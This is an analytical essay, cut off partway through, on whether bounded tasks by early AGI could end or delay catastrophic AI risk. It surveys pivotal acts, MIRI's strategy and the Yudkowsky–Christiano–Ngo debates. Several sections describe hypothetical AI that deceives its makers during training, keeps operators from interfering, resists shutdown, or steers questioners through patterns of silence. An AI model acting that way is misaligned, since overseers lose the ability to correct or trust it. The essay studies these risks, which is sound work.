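# Whether bounded tasks done by early AGI could end or postpone the acute risk from AI

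## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, across many fields. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to aim at what its developers intend. Many alignment researchers fear that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The acute risk period is their term for the time during which some actor could soon cause such a catastrophe by building advanced AI or losing control of it.

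A task-limited AGI is a generally capable system that people build or operate to do bounded tasks they choose, and then to stop. A bounded task has a stated goal, a limited scope and a stopping point. "Design a vaccine against this virus" could be a bounded task, but "make people healthier" could not, because there is always more to do. The dispute is over whether the first AGIs could complete some small set of bounded tasks that would end the acute risk period, or would postpone catastrophe long enough for something else to end it. Tasks with that effect are called strategically sufficient. Some researchers hope to find such tasks and limit the first AGI to them. Others think that any task with so large an effect needs a system too dangerous to limit to any set of tasks.

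### What a bounded task is, and why it might be safer

Much of the vocabulary comes from Arbital, a reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out many of his ideas on alignment. Arbital's entry *Task-directed AGI* uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A "genie" is an AI that carries out orders of limited scope, one after another, while a "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals.

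The makers of a genie have to convey only one job to it, whereas the makers of a sovereign would have to convey everything that matters to people. "Cure cancer", with the proviso that no patients die of the cure and nothing else goes badly wrong, is still hard to specify, but plausibly much easier than the whole of human value. A genie can also ask its users questions during a task, if it notices that there is something to ask. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, but a genie needs only the capabilities its job requires, which should leave fewer things to align. Arbital claims only that these advantages reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Genies also create a moral hazard, because whoever commands one faces the temptation to misuse it for as long as it runs.

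Giving a task a stopping point is harder than it looks. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey had instead given the broomstick a score U, equal to 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The task then has one cauldron, one deadline and a maximum score of 1, but these limits don't bound the broomstick's effort if it always picks the plan with the highest expected score. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or its memory may be faulty. If another bucket would raise its confidence from 0.9990 to 0.9991, the plan with another bucket has a higher expected score, and so does the plan with one more after that. There is always a slightly better plan that takes more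 work, so the broomstick will do as much as its strength allows.

The repair is to change the broomstick's decision rule so that it accepts any plan π whose expected score, E[U | π], is at least 0.95, carries that plan out, and does no more. A broomstick with this rule can finish. It could still flood the workshop, though, because a flooded workshop contains a full cauldron, and the rule would even allow it to destroy the world soon afterwards. Designers would have to add limits on effort and side effects. They would also have to check every part of the machine, because a single subroutine that tries to save memory "as far as possible" brings back the open-ended aim.

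Designers also cannot simply leave out the dangerous abilities. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that a general system uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, so its makers have no separate module for each that they could build to different strengths. Greater power is also useful for almost any goal, so the tendency to seek it would presumably appear throughout the system, and designers would have to prevent it in each place.

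Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the bargain was worth making. In a long exchange on Arbital, he compared the genie with a system that predicts what instruction a person would give and acts on the prediction, consulting the person only occasionally. The genie has to wait for a human at every medium- or long-term decision. Christiano thought this would soon become impractical and that the burden would compound, because people would need AI help to make those decisions well, and the systems helping them would also need human decisions. The reply was that a conservative genie can make a burrito with few side effects without being able to predict everything people might think about burrito-making, and that this is plausibly much easier to learn than the full prediction. Neither side had a working system, so the exchange settles little about which design is safer. Christiano's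 concern about the burden of human decisions still matters, because a task-limited AGI would have to do its work in a world where competitors may run their systems without such limits.

### Why a safe system is not enough

Anyone can build a perfectly safe AI system. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Both are passively safe, meaning they are too weak to do great harm whatever they might aim at, but neither affects what other people build.

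The same entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces in it. The aces are superintelligences, systems far beyond human ability, and the red ones are good for humanity and the black ones ruinous. A chess program or a voice assistant is a low card, and the dealing continues after it. The dealing also continues if a developer builds a harmless AGI and does nothing more with it. A card would change the game if it stopped the dealing or shifted the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but the game would continue as before.

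A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects with AI. Arbital defines pivotal acts more strictly, as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and calls the term "guarded", meaning that its users should resist stretching it. This was meant to prevent a kind of special pleading in which someone proposes a project, critics show that it would not change the situation much, and the proposer answers that it is still relevant in some roundabout way.

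An AI could be boxed in so tightly that it can only output proofs of theorems chosen beforehand, in a form that a simple program can check. This AI would not be pivotal, even if it advanced mathematics and so helped alignment research, because mathematical progress has many other inputs, alignment would remain unsolved, and the other developers would carry on as before. Arbital contrasts this with a genie that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of research takes under four days. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be the only such copies in existence, and they would have time to check their work while everyone else was in a hurry. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal by the same standard, and a world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is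 a borderline case.

If many modest improvements can add up to safety, a strict vocabulary that covers only decisive moves will leave them out. Andrew Critch, who also works on AI risk, accepts the need for a large change of course but objects to getting it from a single agent. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he looks instead to pivotal processes, in which many people and institutions take separate steps that together bring about a change as large as a pivotal act would.

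"Pivotal" has a narrower meaning now than in older texts. It first covered any event that decided the long-run outcome, including an AI turning the universe into paperclips. This left researchers without a short name for the good events, and by late 2021, according to Arbital, they were using "pivotal act" only for those. The bad events are now called "existential catastrophes", and the two kinds together are called "astronomically significant events". A claim that pivotal events are easy to cause is far more plausible under the older meaning, which includes catastrophes.

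A second drift loosened the term. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dates the Arbital write-up to 2015 but recalls hearing people discuss the term only from 2020, with a rapid spread once MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. He thought most people had picked it up from context and never read the definition, and that some now applied it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that an act that secures six years is enough if there is a second plan that will succeed provided humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. Without a second plan, the commenter added, the delay has to last as long as it turns out to be needed.

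That condition separates buying time from ending the risk. Buying time means delaying the arrival of dangerous AI without removing the danger. Ending the risk means bringing about a lasting state in which no actor can cause an AI catastrophe at short notice.

### MIRI's chain of December 2017

A list that MIRI (2017) published in a fundraising appeal shows most clearly how bounded tasks fit into a larger strategy. MIRI started from the outcome it wanted and asked at each step what the most likely way of getting there would be.

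1. The aim is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. Nobody can yet say with confidence what that looks like, and anyone who rushes to lock in one conception of it is likely to make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous systems.
3. Before that, the acute risk period has to end, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions under strong time pressure to turn out catastrophically.
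4. Ending it takes some risk-mitigating technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is for task-directed AGI systems to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks".
6. This requires a "minimal aligned AGI", one with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.
7. Two factors would explain a success of this kind. One is a project with a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, and with tight security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. The other is that the project's developers understand which problems each part of their system is solving and how the parts interact.
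8. Such understanding depends on leading researchers steering early towards kinds of AGI that are comparatively easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

Everything in the list is conditional on things going well. It describes what MIRI would have been least surprised to find in the history of a world that came through, and gives no probability that the world will come through. MIRI allowed for other routes that it thought less likely, and it believed that no existing project met all the conditions in step 7. Some readers nevertheless took the list for MIRI's own programme. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*: MIRI was doing research that bore on step 8 and was not trying to develop AGI. (It has since changed its strategy.)

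The argument has the least support at steps 4 and 5, on which the whole idea of a strategically sufficient task depends. MIRI wrote that a number of plausible future technologies could end the acute risk period, but its list names neither the technologies nor the science and engineering tasks. When a reader asked for the promised details, the answer was that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. That may well be a good reason not to publish the details, but without a worked example in the list, the existence of such a task remains only something MIRI expects.

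The term "minimally aligned AGI" led some readers to conclude that MIRI wanted developers to do as little alignment work as possible and deploy at once. Others thought that MIRI was offering weakness as a substitute for careful engineering. Bensinger clarified that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it no more capability than the job needs. Each further capability adds some difficulty and some new points of failure. A good plan should also fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended, so a team is already in a bad position if it knows of an unsolved flaw and relies on keeping its first AGI too weak for the flaw to show.

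Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs which follow it from destroying the world six months later. He measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AGI, so a plan with few alarming physical steps can be the worse choice if the AGI must search for strategies across every field of knowledge at once. One commenter under Bensinger's post questioned whether a minimal system is possible. A machine either grasps all of arithmetic or is useless at it, and the commenter suggested that general intelligence may be similar. If so, there is no intermediate level of ability at which to stop. The commenter offers only an analogy, not evidence, but the hope for task-limited AGI does depend on such a level existing.

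### Four tests for a candidate task

A task has to pass four tests before its completion could do what steps 3 to 6 of the chain require.

1. It stops other actors from causing a catastrophe.
2. People cannot already do it without the AI.
3. Developers can keep the system that does it safe.
4. The effect lasts long enough.

A task might help stop other actors in several ways. It might support capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, stopping or steering the growth of AI capability for safety. It might strengthen defences against dangerous systems that others have built. Its success would then depend heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully in a given domain compared with defending successfully. Or the task might be automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research that makes later AI systems safe. The results of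 that research would stop other actors only if other developers adopted them or someone used them to build a system that does the stopping.

The test of whether people can already do a task is needed because an AGI is a dangerous tool. If governments could set up a monitoring regime with the means they have, then they lack agreement, and an AGI would add a new hazard without helping them agree. Whether a pause is long enough depends on what comes next. Six years is long enough if some other plan needs five, but not if no one has a plan.

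Most proposals pass some of these tests easily. The painted rock is safe. A cure for cancer would last, and is probably beyond what people can now do unaided. Passing all four tests together is difficult. The strongest conflict is between safety and the demand for something people cannot do, since a task further beyond human reach will usually need a more capable system. Yudkowsky, in a later essay on MIRI's website, sees no option of everyone retreating to safe, weak problems. The hope for task-limited AGI is that a system its makers can still control will be able to do a task hard enough to matter.

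No one has observed a task-limited AGI end an acute risk period, so all the evidence is indirect. Arguments from first principles can show which assumptions a position needs. Design studies can establish whether anyone can specify a useful task in detail. Quantitative models can show how much the answer depends on the assumed numbers. Experiments with existing AI systems measure how well they do bounded research, and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their tasks bear on whether limits hold in practice. Historical cases include decisive technical feats and delays that people used or wasted, but none relied on a machine that might have had its own aims.

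## The argument that every sufficient task is too dangerous to bound

Yudkowsky set out the conflict between safety and usefulness most fully in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay listing reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In points 4 to 11, he argues that no system can be weak enough to be harmless and still do something large enough to matter.

He sets a low standard for safety. He would accept an AGI that carried out a decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that developers can solve it in the time they have, without being able to recover from a first serious failure.

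### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not write the eight points as a formal argument, but they can be put into that form without much strain.

1. Rivals catch up within a time limit. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, and weaker actors will follow. If the major developers all hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth.
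2. A weak system does not stop those rivals.
3. Stopping them takes great power. While only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for some single very large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one.
4. A system with that much power is not passively safe. People cannot do the task themselves, so the system must be able to work out things that they could not, and such a system could also kill them.
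5. Skills learned for one task carry over to others, so developers cannot give a system only the harmless ones.
6. Alignment must hold outside the conditions of training. Developers have to train the system while it is too weak to kill anyone, and then rely on what it learned when it is strong enough to kill everyone.

Therefore every strategically sufficient task requires a system that could kill everyone, and its developers will have had no chance to test its alignment at full strength.

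Yudkowsky calls the underlying trade-off "safe-vs-useful". People often ask him why developers don't just use AI to do X, where X sounds safe. Sometimes his answer is that X really takes very powerful thinking. More often it is that doing X would not prevent some other developer from destroying the world six months later. (His example of the other developer was Facebook AI Research.)

### Burning GPUs as a measure of power

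His usual example of a large enough task is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying every graphics processing unit, the kind of chip developers use to train large AI systems. In his version, the AGI builds nanomachines that hunt down the chips. He does not propose that anyone do this, because the nanomachines would have to work in an enormously complicated open environment, which would make the system needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because every decisive use of AGI he knows of is outside what people will seriously discuss in public, and he could disown this one if someone took offence. He describes it as "a mild overestimate" of the power a sufficient task would take. If it were not an overestimate, he adds, burning the GPUs would be the smallest sufficient task and he would have to recommend it.

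Yudkowsky then uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately, because the system they describe either could not do anything so powerful or would no longer be easy to align if it could.

The argument depends on burning every GPU being only a "mild" overestimate of the power required. If the smallest sufficient task takes nearly that much power, a proposal that fails the test is useless, but if it takes a hundredth as much, the test rejects proposals that would have worked. Yudkowsky doesn't calculate the power required. He says that any realistic attempt to name a way of stopping half a dozen other developers leads to similarly dangerous abilities, so his estimate rests on the same survey of possible tasks as his conclusion. Burning every GPU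 also requires both inventing a new technology and imposing it on people who resist. A task that other actors accepted would take much less power to carry out, even if the technology were just as hard to invent.

### Whether a weak but decisive task could exist

Optimists are looking for what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act", a task that an AI could do while remaining passively safe, that would prevent other AGIs from destroying the world, and that people could not simply do today. He observes that nobody has successfully named one and concludes that there are none.

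The failure to name such a task is stronger evidence the harder people have looked for one. Yudkowsky says people have tried. But they belonged to a small research community, and some of their thinking was private. In 2017, MIRI declined to publish the tasks it had in mind. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many candidates anyone examined or why each one failed.

He also has a stronger, general reason for thinking that none exists. People who want to stop dangerous AI face about equally capable actors who do not want to be stopped. To win, they need a system that can find a way they were not close to finding themselves, and such a system is not weak. One supporter made the related argument on a forum that an AI that can get past rival laboratories' defences can probably also get past those of the laboratory that built it.

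The argument about rival laboratories covers only tasks that work by overpowering someone. The more general argument also has a gap, since some tasks are beyond people because of the amount of work involved, not the difficulty. Suppose a project would take ten thousand engineers ten years. Nobody could finish it within two years, even if people understood every step. A large number of fast, cheap AI workers with roughly human ability might finish it, and none of them would need an idea beyond human reach. That many workers could well be dangerous together, so the example is not a pivotal weak act, but it shows that a system need not be smarter than people to do what they cannot do in time.

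Other critics objected that Yudkowsky sorts AI systems into weak ones that are no help and strong ones that are lethal, and leaves out everything in between. His defenders had a good answer. Let *u* be the lowest level of ability at which an AI could complete some sufficient task, and *d* the lowest level at which an unaligned AI could kill everyone. An AI too weak to kill everyone can complete the task only if *u* is lower than *d*. Gradual progress guarantees systems at every level between weak and strong, but it does not put *u* below *d*. If *d* is lower, developers will pass through a period in which their systems are already dangerous but not yet able to complete the task. The defenders therefore asked the critics to name a sufficient task that a system below *d* could do, so that both sides could argue about a definite case.

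### Dangerous abilities and dangerous behaviour

Even if *d* does come first, developers might still be able to make a sufficient system safe by design, though it would not be passively safe through weakness. Yudkowsky himself compares such a system to a nuclear core, which will melt down unless its designers give it the right properties and its operators maintain them, and people do run nuclear reactors.

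MIRI's 2017 strategy was compatible with all of this, since it called for an *aligned* AGI with few capabilities. Developers also have to design and maintain limits on effort and side effects. So points 4 to 11 are objections to relying on weakness in place of alignment, but not, by themselves, to building a system that is both aligned and limited.

Yudkowsky also rejects the aligned and limited system, for reasons he gives later in the essay. Such a system would have to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it and switch it off. He thinks this runs against the nature of goal-directed reasoning, because being switched off would stop a machine from fetching coffee or achieving almost any other goal. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky considers corrigibility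 less hopeless than building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, but "still lethally unworkable".

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the essay, Christiano (2022) thinks that MIRI's failure is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because society has put very little total effort into the problem and he doubts that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. He concludes that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. It may be very hard, and he thinks developers may fail at it even if it is easy. Yudkowsky all but rules out the possibility that it is easy.

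### How much planning a decisive task requires

Yudkowsky illustrates how skills carry over by saying that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for one works for the other. That is plainly true of cars, but it is less clear that a method for designing chips or proving theorems would also work for deceiving people and seizing power. Points 4 to 11 contain little about whether skills carry over between tasks this different.

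Yudkowsky had argued about it at length in late 2021 with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated their conversations, which took place in a chat group, and MIRI published the transcripts with very little editing. Ngo expected AI systems to become much better than people at understanding the world before they became much better at seeking power. In between, he thought, they might do decisive work such as alignment research without having large ambitions or being able to pursue them over long periods. He began his written case, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by pointing out that AI systems had met "grand challenges" such as chess while being far less general than people had expected.

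Yudkowsky thought that the abilities Ngo was separating rely on mostly the same mechanisms. He argued that to do something decisive, a system must find a plan that achieves a narrow goal in a complicated world and still works when things go wrong. A system that can find such plans can also find ways to keep its operators from interfering, which would help it achieve almost any goal. In humans, for example, the abilities used to chip handaxes and deal with one another also turned out to be good for proving theorems, so he would not be surprised if an AI's skill at proving theorems extended to handling people.

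One reader pointed out that evolution never selected humans for proving theorems, so human mathematicians had to reuse abilities that had evolved for other purposes. An AI that learned mathematics from the start would not have to. The human case therefore shows that one kind of mind can do both mathematics and management, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky, but it does not show that every mind good at mathematics will be good at managing people.

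In another of their conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to turn the disagreement into predictions. Ngo claimed that before anyone built AGI, AI systems would be better at scientific research than a "village idiot", or, as he was happy to substitute, a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence. Such a person still has the general intelligence that chimpanzees lack, and has much the same kind of brain as Einstein. Ngo thought it would be surprising if narrow AI surpassed this person at research and then stopped improving in the small gap before Einstein. If he was right, narrow systems should eventually do first-rate science.

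Yudkowsky suspected that the methods of the day, without much general intelligence, would stop short of the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction. As a test, he suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Yudkowsky didn't accept the comparison, because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He also thought that rearranging sentences about economics had as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. A later model might debate an economics professor well, but he would not count that as science if it had picked up its arguments from the internet. An AI paper that passed peer review would not have changed his mind much either, because he thought that many published papers by humans contribute nothing to real science. Ngo replied that this was not unreasonable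 but made it harder to find a test whose result they would predict differently.

Yudkowsky conceded that he had slightly underestimated the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein, citing the couple of years that Go programs had taken to get from professional strength to beating the world's best players. He still thought it would be "quite weird" if AGIs could converse like people and run their own companies for a long time while remaining poor at science. Soares suggested that the crux was how useful the "shallow" kind of AI would become before dangerous things happened. That is still the right question, though GPT-3's failings are no guide to present systems. Experiments can help answer it by measuring how well a system does research and how well it escapes control.

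In a forum exchange about the dialogues, one participant defended Yudkowsky's view with an example from chess. A person who has to play excellent chess will get a copy of a strong chess program rather than study the game. To beat the strongest program in the world, the person will first seek money and other resources. The participant argued that for most things worth doing, gathering power is easier than solving the problem directly by methods known to be safe, so a powerful general system will at some point find the easier route.

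The other participant agreed with nearly all of this but was asking instead how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. "Agentic" here means, roughly, good at gaining and using power in the world. A highly intelligent and highly agentic AI would probably do undesirable things if given almost any task, including a decisive one. Its behaviour on a decisive task is therefore very little evidence about whether the task needs an AI of that kind.

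The first participant then asked whether the hope was for a narrow, simple system. The other did not expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by present standards, but hoped for one with a comparative advantage in science. This participant argued that humans took over the world without solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, because evolution had made them better at building civilisations than at mathematics. Developers might produce an AI with the opposite profile, good at science and still relatively bad at taking over the world. The participant accepted that a capable enough system could take over even if that were the thing it did worst, so the hope applied only to the first systems able to do a decisive task.

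If abilities can develop separately in this way, *u* and *d* are no longer two points on a single scale, and a system might be very capable at science without yet being dangerous. This seems most plausible when the AI's job is to produce a proof or a design for people to use, and least plausible when it must act in the world against people who resist, as a GPU-burner would. Yudkowsky measures power by the kind of task least favourable to this possibility, so anyone who accepts his measure has already conceded much of what Ngo wanted to dispute.

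### Learning from safe trials

Developers cannot teach a lethal system good behaviour by penalising it whenever it kills somebody. Yudkowsky infers that they must train it in safe conditions and that its alignment must then survive a large jump to dangerous ones. They also cannot practise the real task. A million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much, and nobody would get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice.

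He adds that some problems will not appear at all at the safe level, such as an AI deliberately behaving well to deceive its makers. If these problems appear as early as the typical alignment problem, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after them. He also points to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people strictly for reproductive success, but they invented contraception once they were clever enough.

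Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and learn from them by trial and error. They can also study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the problems it hides won't affect the outcome, and if they succeed, they can study those problems next. He also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human ability, though the method might fail far beyond it.

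He also doubts that there will be a single large jump. Developers can keep training a system as its ability gradually rises. They would train it on smaller tasks with quick feedback, rather than on "build nanotechnology" as one enormous task, and combine those skills in large projects that would involve many people at first and fewer over time. A commenter who agreed with most of Christiano's list was not sure that this answers Yudkowsky's point. The commenter took that point to be that a system that practises only on weak tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology or picks up the general core of intelligence along the way, and then kills people when they ask for nanotechnology. Christiano's proposal helps only if the combined project can be much more capable than any of its parts without any part acquiring that core.

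Yudkowsky doubts that human checking could catch a dangerous plan before anyone carried it out. If people could not have made the plan themselves, he argues, it must draw on facts about the world that they don't know, so they cannot foresee everything it will do. He concludes that no output of an AGI can be both decisive and checkable by humans. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a result is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development.

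Whether Christiano's rule applies depends on the task. People can check a mathematical proof line by line, but they have no comparable method for a plan whose effects depend on what millions of other people do. His experience also comes from fields where the author of a result is seldom trying to fool the reviewer. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that may be trying to do so, and he notes that nobody could fully vouch for the work of an unaligned human of equal intelligence either. Christiano answers that an AI built for research would probably become superhuman at research before manipulation, since its training and tools would all serve research. The case for checking therefore depends, again, on whether an AI can become superhuman at one ability without becoming superhuman at another.

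### One actor, one act and a short lead

Yudkowsky imagines that only one or a few developers have AGI, and that somebody must use it for one very large act before other developers get it. The time available varies within *AGI Ruin*. Rivals destroy the world after six months in some places, after a year or two in others, and in one after "six months or three years". The difference matters because hardly any institution could respond within six months, but in three years governments could pass laws, and a series of AI systems could each do part of the work.

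Christiano thinks the whole notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided. Aligned systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned AI is. They could also use up the "free energy", meaning the unclaimed resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. No one of these effects would have to be decisive by itself. (Whether many smaller tasks could really add up to safety is a separate dispute.)

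He also expects AI to improve itself much as human researchers improve it now, and to get better at this gradually. Before any system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would have either killed people in more ordinary ways or transformed human research. An AI that could double the pace of AI research could presumably speed up alignment research as well. If this is right, no laboratory will ever be the only one with a vastly superior machine and have to decide what to do with it.

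Christiano concedes, however, that once AI has a large impact, the world will probably become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and perhaps within months. He expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. He agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed. When a commenter questioned his claim that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of the world, he withdrew it. He also says that he states most of his disagreements without argument. His list shows that a well-informed researcher can reject Yudkowsky's view, but it does little to prove the alternative.

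On the forums, Yudkowsky's defenders questioned whether a world full of aligned AI would be safe. If attack is easier than defence, they argued, one unaligned system could kill everyone even if many aligned systems were just as capable. And if one system could suddenly multiply its power, by improving itself or seizing other people's computers, it would hardly matter that the systems had been evenly matched before. Others replied that calendar time is misleading, because a great deal of defensive work and negotiation could fit into a few years if AI systems did most of the thinking and represented human interests reasonably well. This reply depends on developers being able to align systems that are as capable as the unaligned ones, and Yudkowsky is very sceptical that they can. The disagreement about pivotal acts therefore depends on older disagreements about how suddenly AI will gain power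 and how hard it is to align.

Christiano also objects on political grounds. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it only to enforce a limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. He argues that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond. Success through ordinary political influence would be historically unusual, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival by any route. Critch also objects to one party acting alone.

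Yudkowsky's first premise makes an exception to the time limit if progress in hardware and software halts completely everywhere. He plainly doesn't expect that to happen, and he cites large AI laboratories whose leaders openly disdained talk of safety. But he also regards the aligned GPU-burner as out of reach, and points 4 to 11 don't compare the difficulty of building one with the difficulty of getting governments to agree to a halt.

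## Candidate tasks tested one by one

The quickest way to refute Yudkowsky would be to name a task that a limited system could do and that would still stop everyone else. The same few candidates recur in published discussions. Each has to pass all four tests: it must stop other actors, be beyond what people can do unaided, stay safe, and last long enough.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

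An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In a dialogue on Arbital, Alice proposes increasingly strict restrictions to make an oracle safe, and Bob looks for ways around them. She seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon, hides from it what hardware it runs on, and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob points out that a few bits are still dangerous if they tell people which of two policies to follow, since nobody can check the advice. Alice falls back on a machine that only proves theorems chosen beforehand. Nobody may read the proofs, and the program that checks them outputs only 1 or 0. Bob agrees that this might work but asks how it would save the world.

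Alice answers that the oracle could take mathematics beyond what people would achieve in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would advance by decades, but thinks MIRI's own research would advance by a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out what to prove. An oracle that could also suggest theorems would help with that, but its suggestions would give it ample opportunity to influence the design of future AI.

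AI systems already do some of this work. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, surveys several AI provers and describes a project that translated a whole research paper into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. No developer has stopped building more capable systems because of proofs like these.

A 2022 forum proposal, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, describes how to get a full solution from an oracle that answers only yes or no, without letting it choose the content. People specify a problem and ask about its shortest solution, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several, so that only one string of binary digits qualifies. They then ask about one digit at a time, so a solution a thousand digits long takes about a thousand questions. The oracle has to prove its negative answers too, which can be much harder than presenting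 a solution. For this the proposal uses interactive proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier exchanges messages with a powerful prover it does not trust. If the verifier can make random choices that the prover cannot see, it can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation would take.

The oracle's only remaining freedom is to fail to answer. Over *k* questions, this could give it up to 2^*k* patterns of answers and silences, which it might use to steer its questioners towards a plan they would not otherwise have chosen. According to the proposal itself, this problem could be fatal, and nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions that matter, which was also Bob's complaint.

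*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that an AI prove that a particular system or action will stay within stated limits. The AI would have to supply the proof before anyone carried out its recommendation, and people could check the proof without trusting the AI. This could change the situation if every developer's machines required such proofs. But an AI that supplies proofs cannot make every developer install the checks, and the others would still need to stop any developer who refused.

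Someone also has to write "safe" as a formal statement about the physical and social world. According to the lecture on Lean, a proof checker cannot guarantee that a statement means what its author intended. A badly stated theorem in mathematics usually just wastes a proof, but a badly stated safety condition could lead to a dangerous machine being certified as safe.

### Running researchers' brains on computers

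Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a brain as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out.

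If Arbital's genie ran its fifty copied researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, each copy would live through about 192 years in one calendar week, giving the fifty a total of about 9,600 researcher-years. In principle, a project could match that total by hiring 500,000 people for a week, but none of them could think for 192 consecutive years in that week. This difference in consecutive thinking time matters most for problems in which each step depends on the one before.

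Creating the copies would not by itself stop anyone from building dangerous AGI. One proponent suggested using thousands of them to monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Otherwise, the copies would have to solve alignment and get other developers to use the solution. A forum critic questioned whether developers would use it, since people already know that not building strong AGI is perfectly safe, and not all of them follow that policy. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thought it might help people build safe AI.

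Nobody is close to emulating a human brain without an AGI. Researchers have mapped every connection in an adult fruit fly's brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every spike of at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the largest simulation so far ran in 2024 on 14,000 GPUs. It had as many neurons as a human brain and simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual connections. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

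### Why the emulations would be slow

The speed of 10,000 times normal is harder to defend than the idea of emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum analysis, puts the practical limit at about five times normal speed. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips as powerful as an H100, a processor widely used for AI, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. The chips must update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated brain time, and all must finish one step before any can begin the next.

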